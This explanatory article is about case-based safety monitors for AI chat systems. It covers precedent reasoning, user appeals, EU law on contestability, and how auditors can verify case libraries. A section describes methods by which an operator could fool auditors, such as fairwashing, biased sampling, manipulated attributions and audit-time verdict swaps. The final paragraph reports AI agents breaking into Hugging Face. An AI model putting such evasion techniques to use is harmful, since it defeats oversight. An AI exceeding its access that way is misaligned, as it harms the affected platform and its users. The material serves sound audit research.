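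Chen and colleagues' study was one of the five. On the income task, people had done best with examples, then with no AI, then with feature weights. Kenny and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how well each model's order agreed with the human one, and all 14 models scored above zero. This is an easy test, because with only three conditions a random order has an even chance of a positive score. Four models reproduced the human order exactly, and nine scored 0.5, which means they swapped two neighbouring conditions.

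The human order is uncertain because people scored 61.1% with no AI and 60.6% with feature weights, a difference far too small to show which is better. A model that reversed those two would score 0.5 for disagreeing with what may be noise, and could get the same score for the much more serious mistake of failing to put examples first.

The result for biographies matters more for safety monitors because it involves classifying text. The models did so well on that task without help that explanations could improve their answers only slightly. Kenny and colleagues left the task out of their main analysis and advise extra caution with text classification. The same problem could easily arise when a language model reviews flagged messages. Unlike human reviewers, a language model also does not get tired during a shift, and it may misread a message in the same way as a monitor built on a similar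 model.

Even with a correct ranking, an operator would not know how many wrong flags reviewers will overrule. Kenny and colleagues present their method as a complement to tests with people. An operator with ten possible layouts for a case display could use language models to choose two or three, then test those on reviewers using flags already known to be wrong.

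## Can a flagged user contest a verdict by arguing from cases?

If the reviewer upholds the flag on the lock question, the user, who does live in the flat, has to challenge it. Suppose they appeal, and the operator shows them the five stored cases with their labels and reasons, although many operators would have grounds for withholding other people's messages. The user could reply with any of these arguments:

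- **Wrong label.** "The person who asked about leaving no marks may have been a tenant worried about the deposit. That question should never have been flagged."
- **Relevant difference.** "I didn't mention an ex, ask for easy targets or say anything about burglars."
- **Better precedent.** "You allowed the locked-out tenant's question, and mine is more like that one."
- **Wrong rule.** "People should be free to ask how locks work."

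Whether a good argument changes anything depends on how the monitor uses its cases.

| Argument | What the operator must do in a nearest-neighbour vote | What the operator must do with a retrieved-case judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Correct the label and recount | Correct the label and the stored reason, then run the item again |
| Relevant difference | Let a reviewer exclude the case from the vote | Add the argument to the prompt, though the model may ignore it |
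| Better precedent | Let a reviewer add a case that the vote left out | Put the case in the prompt |
| Wrong rule | Change the policy and relabel every case decided under the old one | Do the same, and rewrite the policy in the prompt |

None of these steps affects an ordinary classifier if a program looks up the cases after the classifier gives its verdict. The user then depends on a person who has the power to overrule the classifier.

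A vote handles the wrong-label argument well, since correcting the label on the question about marks is enough to remove the flag. The vote handles the relevant-difference argument badly, because the user has no way to dispute a distance.

A successful appeal also creates a new stored case, which can wrongly clear later users. Suppose the user wins by sending in a tenancy agreement, and the operator stores the lock question with the label "allowed". The next person who types the same words will match that case at distance 0 and get an answer, whether or not they live in the flat. Because the appeal depended on a fact that was not in the message, the operator should either store that fact as part of the case or keep the case out of the vote.

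### When does a difference matter?

Any two cases differ somehow, so a user who can point to any difference at all would win every appeal. The philosopher John Horty's theory of precedential constraint gives a stricter test, which van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, set out in a form that suits data. They describe each case along several dimensions, and each dimension has a direction: some values favour one outcome and some favour the other. Let $P$ be the facts of a precedent with outcome $s$, and let $Q$ be the facts of a new case. The new case is at least as strong for $s$ when this holds on every dimension:

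$$P \preceq_s Q \quad\text{if and only if}\quad P(d) \preceq_s Q(d) \ \text{ for all } d$$

A precedent forces the same outcome in a new case if the new case supports that outcome at least as strongly. For example, when judging the risk that a convicted person will reoffend, more prior offences point to high risk and greater age points to low risk. Suppose a court has judged a 45-year-old man with four prior offences to be high-risk. A 40-year-old man with five must then be high-risk too, since he is younger and has the longer record. The precedent does not force that outcome for a 50-year-old man with five, because he is older than the man in the precedent, which points to lower risk.

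A difference therefore matters only if it makes the new case support the precedent's outcome less strongly. To apply this to the lock question, we list the factors for and against a flag. The table leaves out getting past a lock because all six questions involve it.

| Question | Factor for flagging | Factor for allowing | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's lock question | None | None | Disputed |
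| Locked out of own flat | None | Own home | Allowed |
| Open without leaving marks | Wants to hide the entry | None | Flagged |
| Get into ex's flat | Someone else's home | None | Flagged |
| Quickest locks to pick | Looking for targets | None | Flagged |
| What burglars use | Asks about burglary | None | Flagged |

None of the flagged cases forces a flag, because each has a factor for flagging that the user's question lacks. The tenant's case doesn't force the monitor to allow the question either, because the user never said whose flat it was. The vote flagged the question, but the five precedents leave the verdict open. This is useful for a reviewer to know, and the vote's score doesn't show it.

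Suppose the library also holds the question "How do people pick the lock on a flat door?", which a reviewer allowed as general information. That question has no factors on either side, so the user's question is at least as strong for being allowed, and the precedent forces the monitor to allow it. The vote may not have counted this case, because its wording could make it only the thirtieth nearest. An appeal that considers only the displayed cases would miss the user's best argument. The operator should search the whole library for a case that forces the opposite verdict, which it can do without showing the user anyone's messages.

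The method depends on someone listing the factors and deciding which ones each case has. The reviewer who wrote "wants to hide the entry" may have misread a tenant who wanted to protect the paintwork. But both sides can read that sentence and argue about it, which is easier than arguing about the hundreds of numbers in an embedding.

Forced outcomes are also an incomplete basis for deciding cases. In *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*, Peters, Bex and Prakken describe a study by Nouwens and colleagues of more than 30,000 medical assessments for driving certificates in the Netherlands. Ordinary case-based reasoning was the most accurate method, and both it and a hybrid did better than methods that relied on precedential constraint alone. This suggests that a monitor should use another method to reach its verdicts and use the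 test to check contested ones.

### An argument game that can justify any verdict

When no precedent forces an outcome, lawyers argue about which differences outweigh which. Prakken and Ratsma turned this into a game between two computer-generated players, now called AF-CBA (a fortiori case-based argumentation). A classifier gives a verdict, the proponent defends it and the opponent attacks it. Peters and colleagues describe the moves:

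1. The proponent cites a best precedent, meaning a case with the same outcome and as few relevant differences as possible.
2. The opponent either points out where the new case is weaker than the precedent or cites a case with the opposite outcome.
3. The proponent answers the first kind of attack by arguing that the new case's strengths compensate for its weaknesses. Against an opposing case, the proponent argues that such compensation turns the precedent into one that would force the outcome.

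A player who cannot reply loses that exchange. If the proponent has an answer to everything the opponent could say, those answers form the justification for the verdict.

In one example, a classifier labels an incident with three casualties as terrorism. The proponent cites a terrorist attack with 15 casualties. The opponent objects that three is far fewer. The proponent replies that the less sophisticated weapons in the new incident make up for the lower number of casualties, because in this example such weapons point to terrorism and away from organised crime.

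On the lock question, the proponent of the flag might cite the question about leaving no marks. The opponent would reply that the user never asked to leave no marks. The proponent then needs to show that the user's question is more suspicious than the precedent in some other way, and it isn't. In the original game, however, the proponent can still make the compensation move with an empty list of strengths, which amounts to following the precedent despite the difference. The proponent can therefore always win, even against the allowed question about how people pick locks, although that precedent forces the opposite verdict.

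Prakken and Ratsma designed the game this way so that it could justify whatever the classifier predicts. It needs a library of labelled cases but no access to the classifier. If the words "without the key" had triggered the flag, AF-CBA would still produce an argument about hiding an entry. Even a good argument, with real strengths on the list, may give a reason that played no part in the flag. A user who refuted the argument would show that the flag lacked that justification, but the classifier would still flag the question.

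The operator may also have many precedents to choose from. Researchers applied the original definition of a best precedent to three datasets and found that a case had 82, 76 and 106 of them on average. Van Woerkom and colleagues reduced these averages to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6 by choosing the precedents with the fewest differences and, among those, the ones with the most exact matches. On the lock question, all four flagged cases would still tie, with one relevant difference each. An operator who wants the verdict to look justified would cite whichever of the four sounds worst.

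Peters and colleagues tested a fairer version, in which the result of the game decides the verdict. They removed the guaranteed win, so strengths have to outweigh weaknesses, and had the program argue for both outcomes. If only one side can win, that side's outcome becomes the verdict. If both can win or neither can, the program defaults to the more common outcome. On the lock question, neither side could win with the original five cases, but the user's side alone could win when the library included the allowed question about picking locks.

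The results varied widely between datasets. When the task was to predict which telephone customers would leave, the better version of the program found a winning argument for exactly one side in 71% of cases. Its verdicts in those cases were 82% accurate, the same as a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees). When the task was to predict whether convicted people would reoffend, it found a winning argument for exactly one side in only 14% of cases, and for both sides in the other 86%. Its accuracy on the 14% was 75%, compared with 71% for the random forest. When the task was to identify suicide attacks in a terrorism dataset, its overall accuracy was 95%, but 94.8% of the incidents were not suicide attacks, so answering "no" every time would have been almost as accurate.

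The 86% figure is a reason to doubt that precedent will settle appeals, because an advocate using the same library and rules could have made a winning case for either outcome for most of those people. A monitor could still use the game by sending an item to a human reviewer whenever both sides can win or neither can. Peters and colleagues regard a failure to justify either outcome as informative in itself.

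In their experiments, Peters and colleagues based the rules about which features outweigh others on another model's estimates of each feature's importance, so part of the argument still rested on a black box. An operator could instead have people write those rules, for example that living in the flat outweighs a wish to leave no marks, and users could then challenge them too. Peters and colleagues did not test whether people understand the arguments, and they call for a user study.

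### Letting a person decide which precedents apply

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a simpler way to argue about differences. Their program retrieves the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to the new case's. A person or a language model then marks each one as a precedent or not applicable, and the most common decision among the precedents becomes the verdict. In a tie, the closest precedent among the tied decisions determines the verdict.

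This gives the relevant-difference argument a definite effect. If a reviewer applied the procedure to the five lock cases and the user persuaded them that the questions about the ex's flat, easy targets and leaving no marks did not apply, one flagged case and one allowed case would remain. The allowed case, the tenant's question, is the closer of the two, so the monitor would allow the lock question. If the user persuaded the reviewer to exclude only two of the three, the flag would stand by two votes to one.

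Chen and Zhang compared this procedure with decisions based on written rules. They recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities to decide whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 people from a survey platform to rate the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. A decision counted as accurate if it matched what the community's moderators had done or, for toxicity, the average rating from people with similar experience of toxic posts. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using precedents instead of rules.

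| Task and group | People | Language model (GPT-4 Turbo) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, people who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, people who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Comments in r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Comments in r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Comments in r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 | 10.6 |

The gains were statistically significant in every group except r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents may have less to clarify there because the community tolerates borderline comments.

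The effects are large, but the samples are small. The human result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments, and the one for r/Games comes from two such batches. Because there are five comparisons, a cautious reader might also want p-values below 0.01 instead of 0.05. At most one of the human results would meet that threshold, compared with three of the language model's.

After reading the cases, participants also gave their own decision, which did not have to follow the precedents they had chosen. In the four groups where the binding procedure beat written rules, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on rules. The pattern reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where free decisions beat rules by 20 points. So reading relevant cases was often not enough, and much of the benefit seems to have come from having the chosen precedents determine the decision.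 However, Chen and Zhang do not report a direct test of binding against free decisions, and a significant gain over rules for one but not the other is weak evidence that the two differ.

The procedure let participants and the language model see how each past case had been decided while they judged whether it applied. A reviewer who had already made up their mind could therefore mark only the cases that supported their verdict. An operator could prevent this by hiding the past decisions until the reviewer has finished choosing cases.

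Matching past moderators' decisions is a good result only if those decisions were right, and a flagged user may be arguing that they were wrong. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used a fraud-detection model that was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. If those flags had gone into a case library as precedents, a procedure that follows precedent would have upheld more flags like them.

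### The case for and against precedent

Legal scholars have argued for decades about how far past cases should bind later ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies those arguments to AI systems, comparing models that follow written principles with models that reason from cases. Caputo has since begun working with the researchers behind Case Law Grounding, but the paper sets out the objections to reasoning from cases at length.

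One argument for cases is that they give vague words a definite meaning. A model told to be "fair" will apply whatever sense of the word it picked up in training, which its makers can't easily predict. A set of fair decisions gives it something more specific to follow. A monitor's policy has the same problem if it forbids "facilitating burglary" without specifying whether a general question about locks counts.

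The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that people can often agree on a decision without agreeing on the principle behind it. One reviewer might allow the tenant's question because people have a right to enter their own homes, and another because the answer is easy to find anyway. They can store the case as "allowed" without settling which principle justifies it. This helps an operator whose reviewers have different values, but it is less helpful to a user who wants to know the reason, because the reviewers may not share one.

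The main objection to arguing from cases is that precedents cannot determine which similarities matter. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, so reasoning by analogy needs a separate theory of relevance. Sunstein accepts this but thinks general principles are at least as vague. In a monitor, the theory of relevance has to come from either the embedding or a list of factors. Caputo criticises the existing case-based approach for letting experts choose the relevant dimensions, since this excludes everyone else's views, and proposes public deliberation about the dimensions.

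A judge can also reach a decision first and look for analogies afterwards. Sunstein's example is *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation. Oliver Wendell Holmes's opinion cited analogies, but Sunstein thinks Holmes was really relying on a broad idea of public welfare that he had not tested against the relevant precedents. A monitor that looks up cases after reaching its verdict works in the same order, so a user should be able to bring in cases that the operator left out.

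The philosopher Ronald Dworkin noted that people may show courtesy by one custom in one generation and by the opposite custom in the next, so a list of old examples can mislead someone who doesn't understand what courtesy is for. Similarly, an old flag on a question about picking locks might date from a time when the operator was worried about an outbreak of burglaries. A reviewer who knows why the question was flagged can see that the reason no longer applies, but a vote among past cases will still count the flag.

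Caputo concludes that principles and cases are both necessary, because cases show what a principle means in practice and principles show which features of a case matter. An argument that the rule itself is wrong depends on having both. When the US Congress disagrees with how courts have extended their precedents, it can pass a law that overrides them. A user has no such power over a monitor, and citing well-chosen precedents won't help if the operator has consistently applied a bad rule. The operator therefore needs a separate route for complaints about the policy, handled by someone who can change it.

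### What affected people want from an appeal

People may dislike a decision process even when its explanations are accurate. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on how different styles of explanation affect whether people find automated decisions just. The style mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles. When people saw only one, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect. The paper concludes that there may be no best way to explain such decisions.

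Participants' concerns included arbitrariness, loss of dignity and being judged by generalisations. A display of similar cases could provoke the last of these, since a tenant learns from it that the monitor flagged their question because of what suspected burglars had asked. Binns and colleagues, and Dodge and colleagues in 2019, reported that people tended to see case-based explanations as less fair than other kinds. Su and colleagues reply that the explanations in those studies were not faithful. If so, the low ratings may partly reflect that defect, and people might rate a display as fairer if it showed the cases that did decide the verdict. But a tenant could also find it unfair that other people's questions decided the verdict at all, and a faithful display would make that more obvious.

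The chance to appeal does not necessarily make a decision seem fairer. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios) reports a large online experiment in which people contested a social media platform's moderation decisions through different forms of appeal. None of the designs improved people's views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness. These perceptions matter, but the value of an appeal process depends more on how many wrong flags it reverses. An operator can measure this with the same known wrong flags that it uses to test a case display.

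Some users know exactly why a system made a mistake. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) opens with Lance Brown Eyes, whose Facebook account was suspended under a rule requiring real names, although Brown Eyes is a real surname. A case library of correctly labelled invented names could have supported the suspension, and an identity document would have been better evidence against it than any argument about those cases. An appeal form therefore needs room for facts that no stored case contains. In the study's workshops, participants from communities that had had trouble with moderation produced designs that called for representation, better communication and compassion.

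Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to holidaymakers, asking each to imagine that a system designed for the city of Amsterdam had identified their home as a likely illegal rental. Participants wanted information to help them understand the decision and put things right, and they wanted to discuss it with a person. They also wanted help from the authority, outside advisers and others in the same position, and to know who was responsible.

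Stored cases could help flagged users who want to support one another. If each notice gave reference numbers for the cases that changed the verdict, users could discover that the same mislabelled case had caused all their flags. A group with a lawyer might also make some progress in contesting a verdict supported by many cases, which one person could not.

Many people never get to argue their case. *Contestability on the Margins* studied people in the United States and India who had been through the public services process, from application to appeal. They needed an explanation to contest a refusal, but it was not enough, because many were afraid to complain or lacked access to legal knowledge. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* reports interviews with people who had lost their Instagram or TikTok accounts. Transgender users and sex workers faced particularly serious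 barriers when they appealed to the platforms to get their accounts back. Asking users to argue from precedent could add another barrier, since it favours people used to legal argument. It would be fairer to let the user say in ordinary words what the monitor got wrong and have a trained reviewer look for supporting cases.

### What EU law requires

European Union law gives some flagged users a right to reasons and a right to appeal. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a service that stores users' content must give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes a post or suspends an account for breaking the law or the service's terms. The statement must include the facts the service relied on, the rule, why the content breaks it, whether automated tools played a part, and how the user can seek redress.

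Five similar cases would not satisfy Article 17 by themselves, because they do not name a rule. Prajescu and Confalonieri observe that examples leave people to work out the underlying rule, whereas an "if ... then" explanation states it. Cases could still help explain why the content falls under the rule. A good notice might name the rule against helping people enter others' homes and summarize the nearest flagged case and the nearest allowed one.

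Article 20 requires online platforms to offer a free complaints system for at least six months after a decision. It forbids them to settle complaints by automated means alone, so rerunning the vote with a corrected label would not be enough without a qualified person. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, but the platform does not have to accept the result. Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21. Legislators wrote all three articles with posts and accounts in mind, so a chatbot's refusal to answer one question may well fall outside them.

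Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a narrower right to an explanation. When a decision significantly affects a person and relies on certain high-risk AI systems, that person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list of high-risk uses includes systems that watch students for cheating in exams, but not ordinary chatbot monitors. The student would need to learn what part the system played in the decision, and a list of earlier cheating cases would not show that.

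The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions more broadly. As Prajescu and Confalonieri explain, Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, and lets people ask for human intervention and challenge the result. Articles 13 to 15 entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A single flag on a question about locks would rarely have such serious effects, but losing an account that someone depends on for income might.

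In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the meaning of those words in Article 15. In the case, C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a contract to a customer in Austria after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula does not meet this requirement. It suggested that the company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

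The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. Cases that a program looked up after the verdict would probably fail that requirement, as would even a persuasive AF-CBA argument. The cases that voted on the verdict would have a better chance if the operator also explained how the vote works. The court's own suggestion is closer to a counterfactual, such as telling the user that the monitor would have allowed the question if they had written "my own flat".

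If an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, the ruling requires the company to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. An operator that refuses to show a user the locked-out tenant's message could therefore still have to show it to a regulator.

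## What can an auditor verify from the case library?

A regulator who obtains the locked-out tenant's message can check one case in one dispute, but an auditor has to judge the whole monitor. A case library makes part of that job easier because it consists of past decisions that people can read, count and alter. The table lists six checks. "From outside" means that the auditor can only send messages and see the verdicts.

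| Check | What the auditor needs | Possible from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Replay a verdict | The item, the decision record, and the library and models as they stood that day | No |
| Estimate label errors | A random sample of stored cases and the policy behind each label | No |
| Find near-identical cases with opposite labels | Every case's text, embedding, label, date and reason | No |
| Measure coverage | The library and a random sample of traffic | Partly, with matched messages |
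| Swap labels and delete cases | A copy of the monitor whose library the auditor can edit | No |
| Test items unlike any stored case | Verdicts and distances | Partly, without the distances |

### Replaying a verdict

The auditor can replay the flag on the lock question by rerunning the retrieval and the vote with that day's library and models. If the new score is 0.44 and the recorded score is 0.61, either the record is wrong or someone has since changed a case, a model or a setting. The auditor also needs the search index and its settings, because search programs for large libraries usually examine only the most promising regions and can miss a true neighbour. A fair replay of a retrieved-case judge takes several runs.

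*Persona Guardrail* describes Uber's monitor, which enforces a frozen copy of each policy and logs the policy version behind every verdict. Uber keeps the text of only some messages, often reduced or redacted, and deletes it after a set period. This protects users, but nobody can replay a verdict once the text is gone. An operator could compromise by keeping each flagged item until the appeal deadline passes.

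A replay also proves little if the operator can secretly edit the old library. To make such edits detectable, the operator can publish a fingerprint of each version, a short code computed from the whole library that changes if anyone alters even one label. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct while keeping its private inputs hidden. When a user challenges a list of neighbours, the operator proves that the published search method returns exactly that list from the version with that fingerprint. Checking the proof takes milliseconds and reveals nothing else in the library. An operator who had left out the tenant's case, or searched last year's version, could not produce a valid proof.

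The proof takes the question's embedding as given, so the auditor has to check separately that the operator computed the embedding properly. The operator can also refuse to produce a proof. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a related method, but it assumes that the data's owner is honest and only the hosting company might cheat. The method would protect an operator from its cloud provider but wouldn't help a user who distrusts the operator.

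### How many stored labels are wrong?

To estimate the error rate, the auditor draws stored cases at random, has reviewers label them without seeing the existing labels, and counts the mistakes. Suppose a sample of 300 contains none. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of drawing 300 correct cases is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

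If an auditor checks the labels of 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors, the library could still have an error rate of about 1%, which would mean 1,000 wrong labels among 100,000 cases. When a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly three divided by the sample size, so lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. If the 300 cases include six errors, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

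Malarkkan, Wang and Fu (2026), in *Vision*, warn that strong average performance can hide systematic errors in subgroups. If only 15 of the 300 cases are in Polish and all 15 are correct, the upper bound on the Polish error rate is 18%. An auditor who wants a 1% bound needs 300 Polish cases, all correct.

Some cases also affect far more verdicts than others. One mislabelled lock question might vote on thousands of messages, while another case is never used. To account for this, the auditor can take a second sample by picking recent verdicts at random and checking one of the voting cases from each. This estimates the share of votes that come from mislabelled cases.

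An auditor can start searching for near-identical cases with opposite labels without collecting any new labels. A library of 100,000 cases contains about five billion pairs, so a program compares each case only with its nearest neighbours and lists the conflicts. Some conflicts are labelling mistakes, and others arise because the policy changed between the two dates. In others, both labels are right, as with the tenant who "has moved out" and the tenant who "has gone out", and the embedding barely reflects a difference that matters. The stored dates and reasons help the auditor tell these apart. Uber does something similar with its written lists of allowed and blocked requests, looking for entries that overlap and deciding which rule should apply. This check misses any group of similar cases that all have the same wrong label.

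### Where the library is thin

An auditor can check the library's coverage by taking a random sample of traffic and measuring how far each item is from its nearest stored case. This is more useful than counting cases by topic or language, which is easy but would make a library with 500 copies of one scam look better stocked than it is. If the nearest case is more than 0.4 away for 3% of English messages and 35% of Polish ones, the operator knows that the library needs more Polish cases.

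Operators often don't know a user's ethnicity or religion, and may have good reasons not to collect it. The auditor can instead write pairs of messages that differ only in a name, a dialect or a language, and compare the verdicts. This works without access to the monitor's internals if the auditor can send enough messages. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits that estimated the gap between a small classifier's average predictions for two groups. Given a large enough auditing model, more queries reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03.

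The auditor can test what the monitor does when no stored case is close by sending it new slang or questions about an unfamiliar trade. With an editable copy, the auditor can also delete every case on one topic and then ask about it. A well-designed monitor would pass such items to a person. A plain vote among the nearest cases gives a verdict anyway, and five distant cases with the same label produce the highest possible score. Malarkkan and colleagues make the related point that models give unreliable confidence estimates where they have little data. Uber decided against matching messages to stored examples partly because the method worked poorly on new kinds of request. An auditor who sees only verdicts can notice odd decisions on such items but can't tell whether a close case or a distant one produced them.

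### Do the displayed cases affect the verdicts?

For a nearest-neighbour vote, the auditor can calculate the effect of swapping labels or deleting cases from the decision record, provided the record also lists the next few neighbours. For a retrieved-case judge, the auditor can rerun the judge with the labels swapped. On 1,000 random flags, this test has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the swaps reverse 400 of the verdicts, and rerunning the judge without a swap reverses almost none, the labels decide roughly 37% to 43% of flags.

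The auditor should choose the flags and see the individual results, because an operator who runs the test alone could leave out the flags on which the cases made no difference.

### Harmful items that the monitor missed

Operators normally display cases to explain flags, so the cases give no evidence about harmful messages that the monitor allowed. Suppose a monitor reads a million messages and flags 10,000, of which 9,500 are harmful. If one in 10,000 of the allowed messages is harmful, the monitor missed 99 harmful messages and caught 99% of all harmful messages. If one in 100 is harmful, it missed 9,900 and caught 49%. The flags and displayed cases could be the same in both situations.

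Somebody has to read allowed messages to find out which is true. If one in 10,000 is harmful, an auditor who reads 30,000 can expect to find three, but still has a 5% chance of finding none. Reading 30,000 messages of 20 words each takes about 42 hours at 240 words a minute.

The auditor can save time by reading more of the messages that the monitor nearly flagged. Suppose one in 10,000 allowed messages is harmful, and half of the harmful ones are among the 1% of allowed messages that scored just below the threshold. One in 200 of these near misses is harmful, so reading 600 should turn up three. Finding three harmful messages in the remaining 99% would mean reading about 59,000 more, but those three would be among the messages the monitor was most wrong about. The auditor can also send the monitor harmful messages written for the test, although this only measures how well it catches the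 kinds of harm that the auditor thought of.

Operators can collect block rates, and the rate at which a trial policy disagrees with the current one, much more easily than error rates. *Persona Guardrail* warns against treating either as an error rate. A monitor that blocks 1% of messages may be blocking the wrong ones, and a new version that agrees with the current one 99.9% of the time has probably kept most of the current version's mistakes.

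An auditor can measure the monitor's real error rate only on items whose correct verdict someone has established independently. Uber has a stronger language model judge sampled messages without seeing the monitor's verdicts. People then settle the disagreements and check a sample of the agreements, since both models may have made the same mistake.

The monitor's measured error rate depends on the labelling rule. Uber's test set included messages that combine a legitimate request with a forbidden one. When the researchers labelled these as messages to allow, the monitor had wrongly blocked 17.1% of the messages it should have allowed. That figure fell to 3.6% when they labelled them as messages to block, although the monitor's verdicts had not changed. An auditor should therefore settle the labelling rule before counting errors.

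### How an operator could make a poor monitor look sound

The simplest way to mislead a user is to show only the stored cases that agree with the verdict. An auditor who repeats the search will find the tenant's case and see that it is missing from the user's notice. With a proof like V3DB's, the user could detect the omission without access to the library.

The operator could also choose which verdicts the auditor examines. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) presents a program that selects records from an unfair system so that the sample looks fair but otherwise resembles the full data as closely as possible. In the paper's experiments, even a detector with its own independent sample from the same population failed to detect the manipulation. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies statistical tests for this kind of manipulation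 and describes an arms race between companies that fake compliance and auditors who try to catch them. It is safer for the auditor to draw the sample from the full log. To check that the log is complete, the auditor can send messages through ordinary accounts beforehand and then look for them in the log.

If the monitor is an ordinary classifier, the operator could try several attribution methods, which often pick out different training examples, and show the most flattering result. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that belonging to the favoured group would have too. The applicant would then have no evidence of discrimination with which to contest the decision. An auditor can prevent such selective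 reporting by fixing the attribution method in advance, then removing its top examples and retraining the monitor to see whether they mattered.

The operator could still train the monitor so that the chosen explanation method returns the examples the operator wants. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) altered simple image classifiers to give a randomly chosen training example the highest influence score. This worked for 64% to 88% of examples, depending on the image collection, and lowered accuracy by at most three points. An auditor who can submit test items could detect fabricated scores, but would need access to the training process or its logs to detect a manipulated model.

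*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes how an operator could train many models and keep the one that behaves most conveniently, without disclosing the search. Rerunning the code on the same data would not expose this trick, because nobody altered the chosen model after training. The auditor would need a record of the discarded models.

A more serious deception is to display cases that had nothing to do with the verdict. The closest research is on fairwashing, which *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines as promoting a false impression that a model respects ethical values. The paper's program searches for short lists of if-then rules that mostly agree with a biased model but look fairer. In one test, a model predicted high incomes at rates that differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. The program found rules that agreed with 90.8% of the model's predictions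 and had a gap of 5.8 points. For each woman the model rejected in the test, it also found rules that gave the same result as the model and showed no gap among people similar to her. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such explanations can also justify later decisions about people outside the original group, so testing the explanations on new people may not expose the deception.

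People find these explanations persuasive. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that used race and gender to advise on bail, and asked 41 law students whether they would trust it. Of those who saw the model itself, 9.1% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender but matched 98.2% of the model's predictions. The explanation could match so closely because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender. Of six more students who could explore different explanations of the model, only one trusted it. The groups averaged about ten people, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to dismiss.

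These explanations were rules, but stored cases can mislead in the same way. Suppose a monitor flags messages partly because they use a particular dialect, and the operator displays burglary cases beside each flag. An auditor could use a deletion test to show that the verdicts don't depend on those cases, and could detect the dialect's effect by comparing pairs of messages that differ only in dialect.

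Finally, the operator could give better verdicts during the audit than at other times. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes reported a model's response to a different input. An auditing program with access only to yes-or-no verdicts detected the swaps no better than chance, however many queries it made. It did better when it also had access to the model's raw scores and internal activations.

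*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) suggests hiding check queries among the others. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 messages and already knows the verdicts for 50 of them, because ordinary accounts received those verdicts the day before. If the operator alters 60 verdicts without knowing which messages are checks, it has about a 96% chance of altering at least one of the 50 known verdicts.

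### What access do auditors need?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and activations and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers surrounding information, such as training data, code and internal test results. A case library doesn't fit neatly into one category because it is both data to read and a working part of the monitor.

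*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because it provides evidence about the actual system. An outside auditor can measure errors on messages with known answers and compare matched pairs. But Casper and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot study a filter separately from the system around it. If a chatbot declines to answer the lock question, the auditor may not know whether the monitor flagged the question or the chatbot refused. They also warn that explanations from black-box methods are often unreliable.

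Auditors may get much less access than these checks require, even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An auditor working under those terms could not replay a safety monitor's verdict or run a deletion test.

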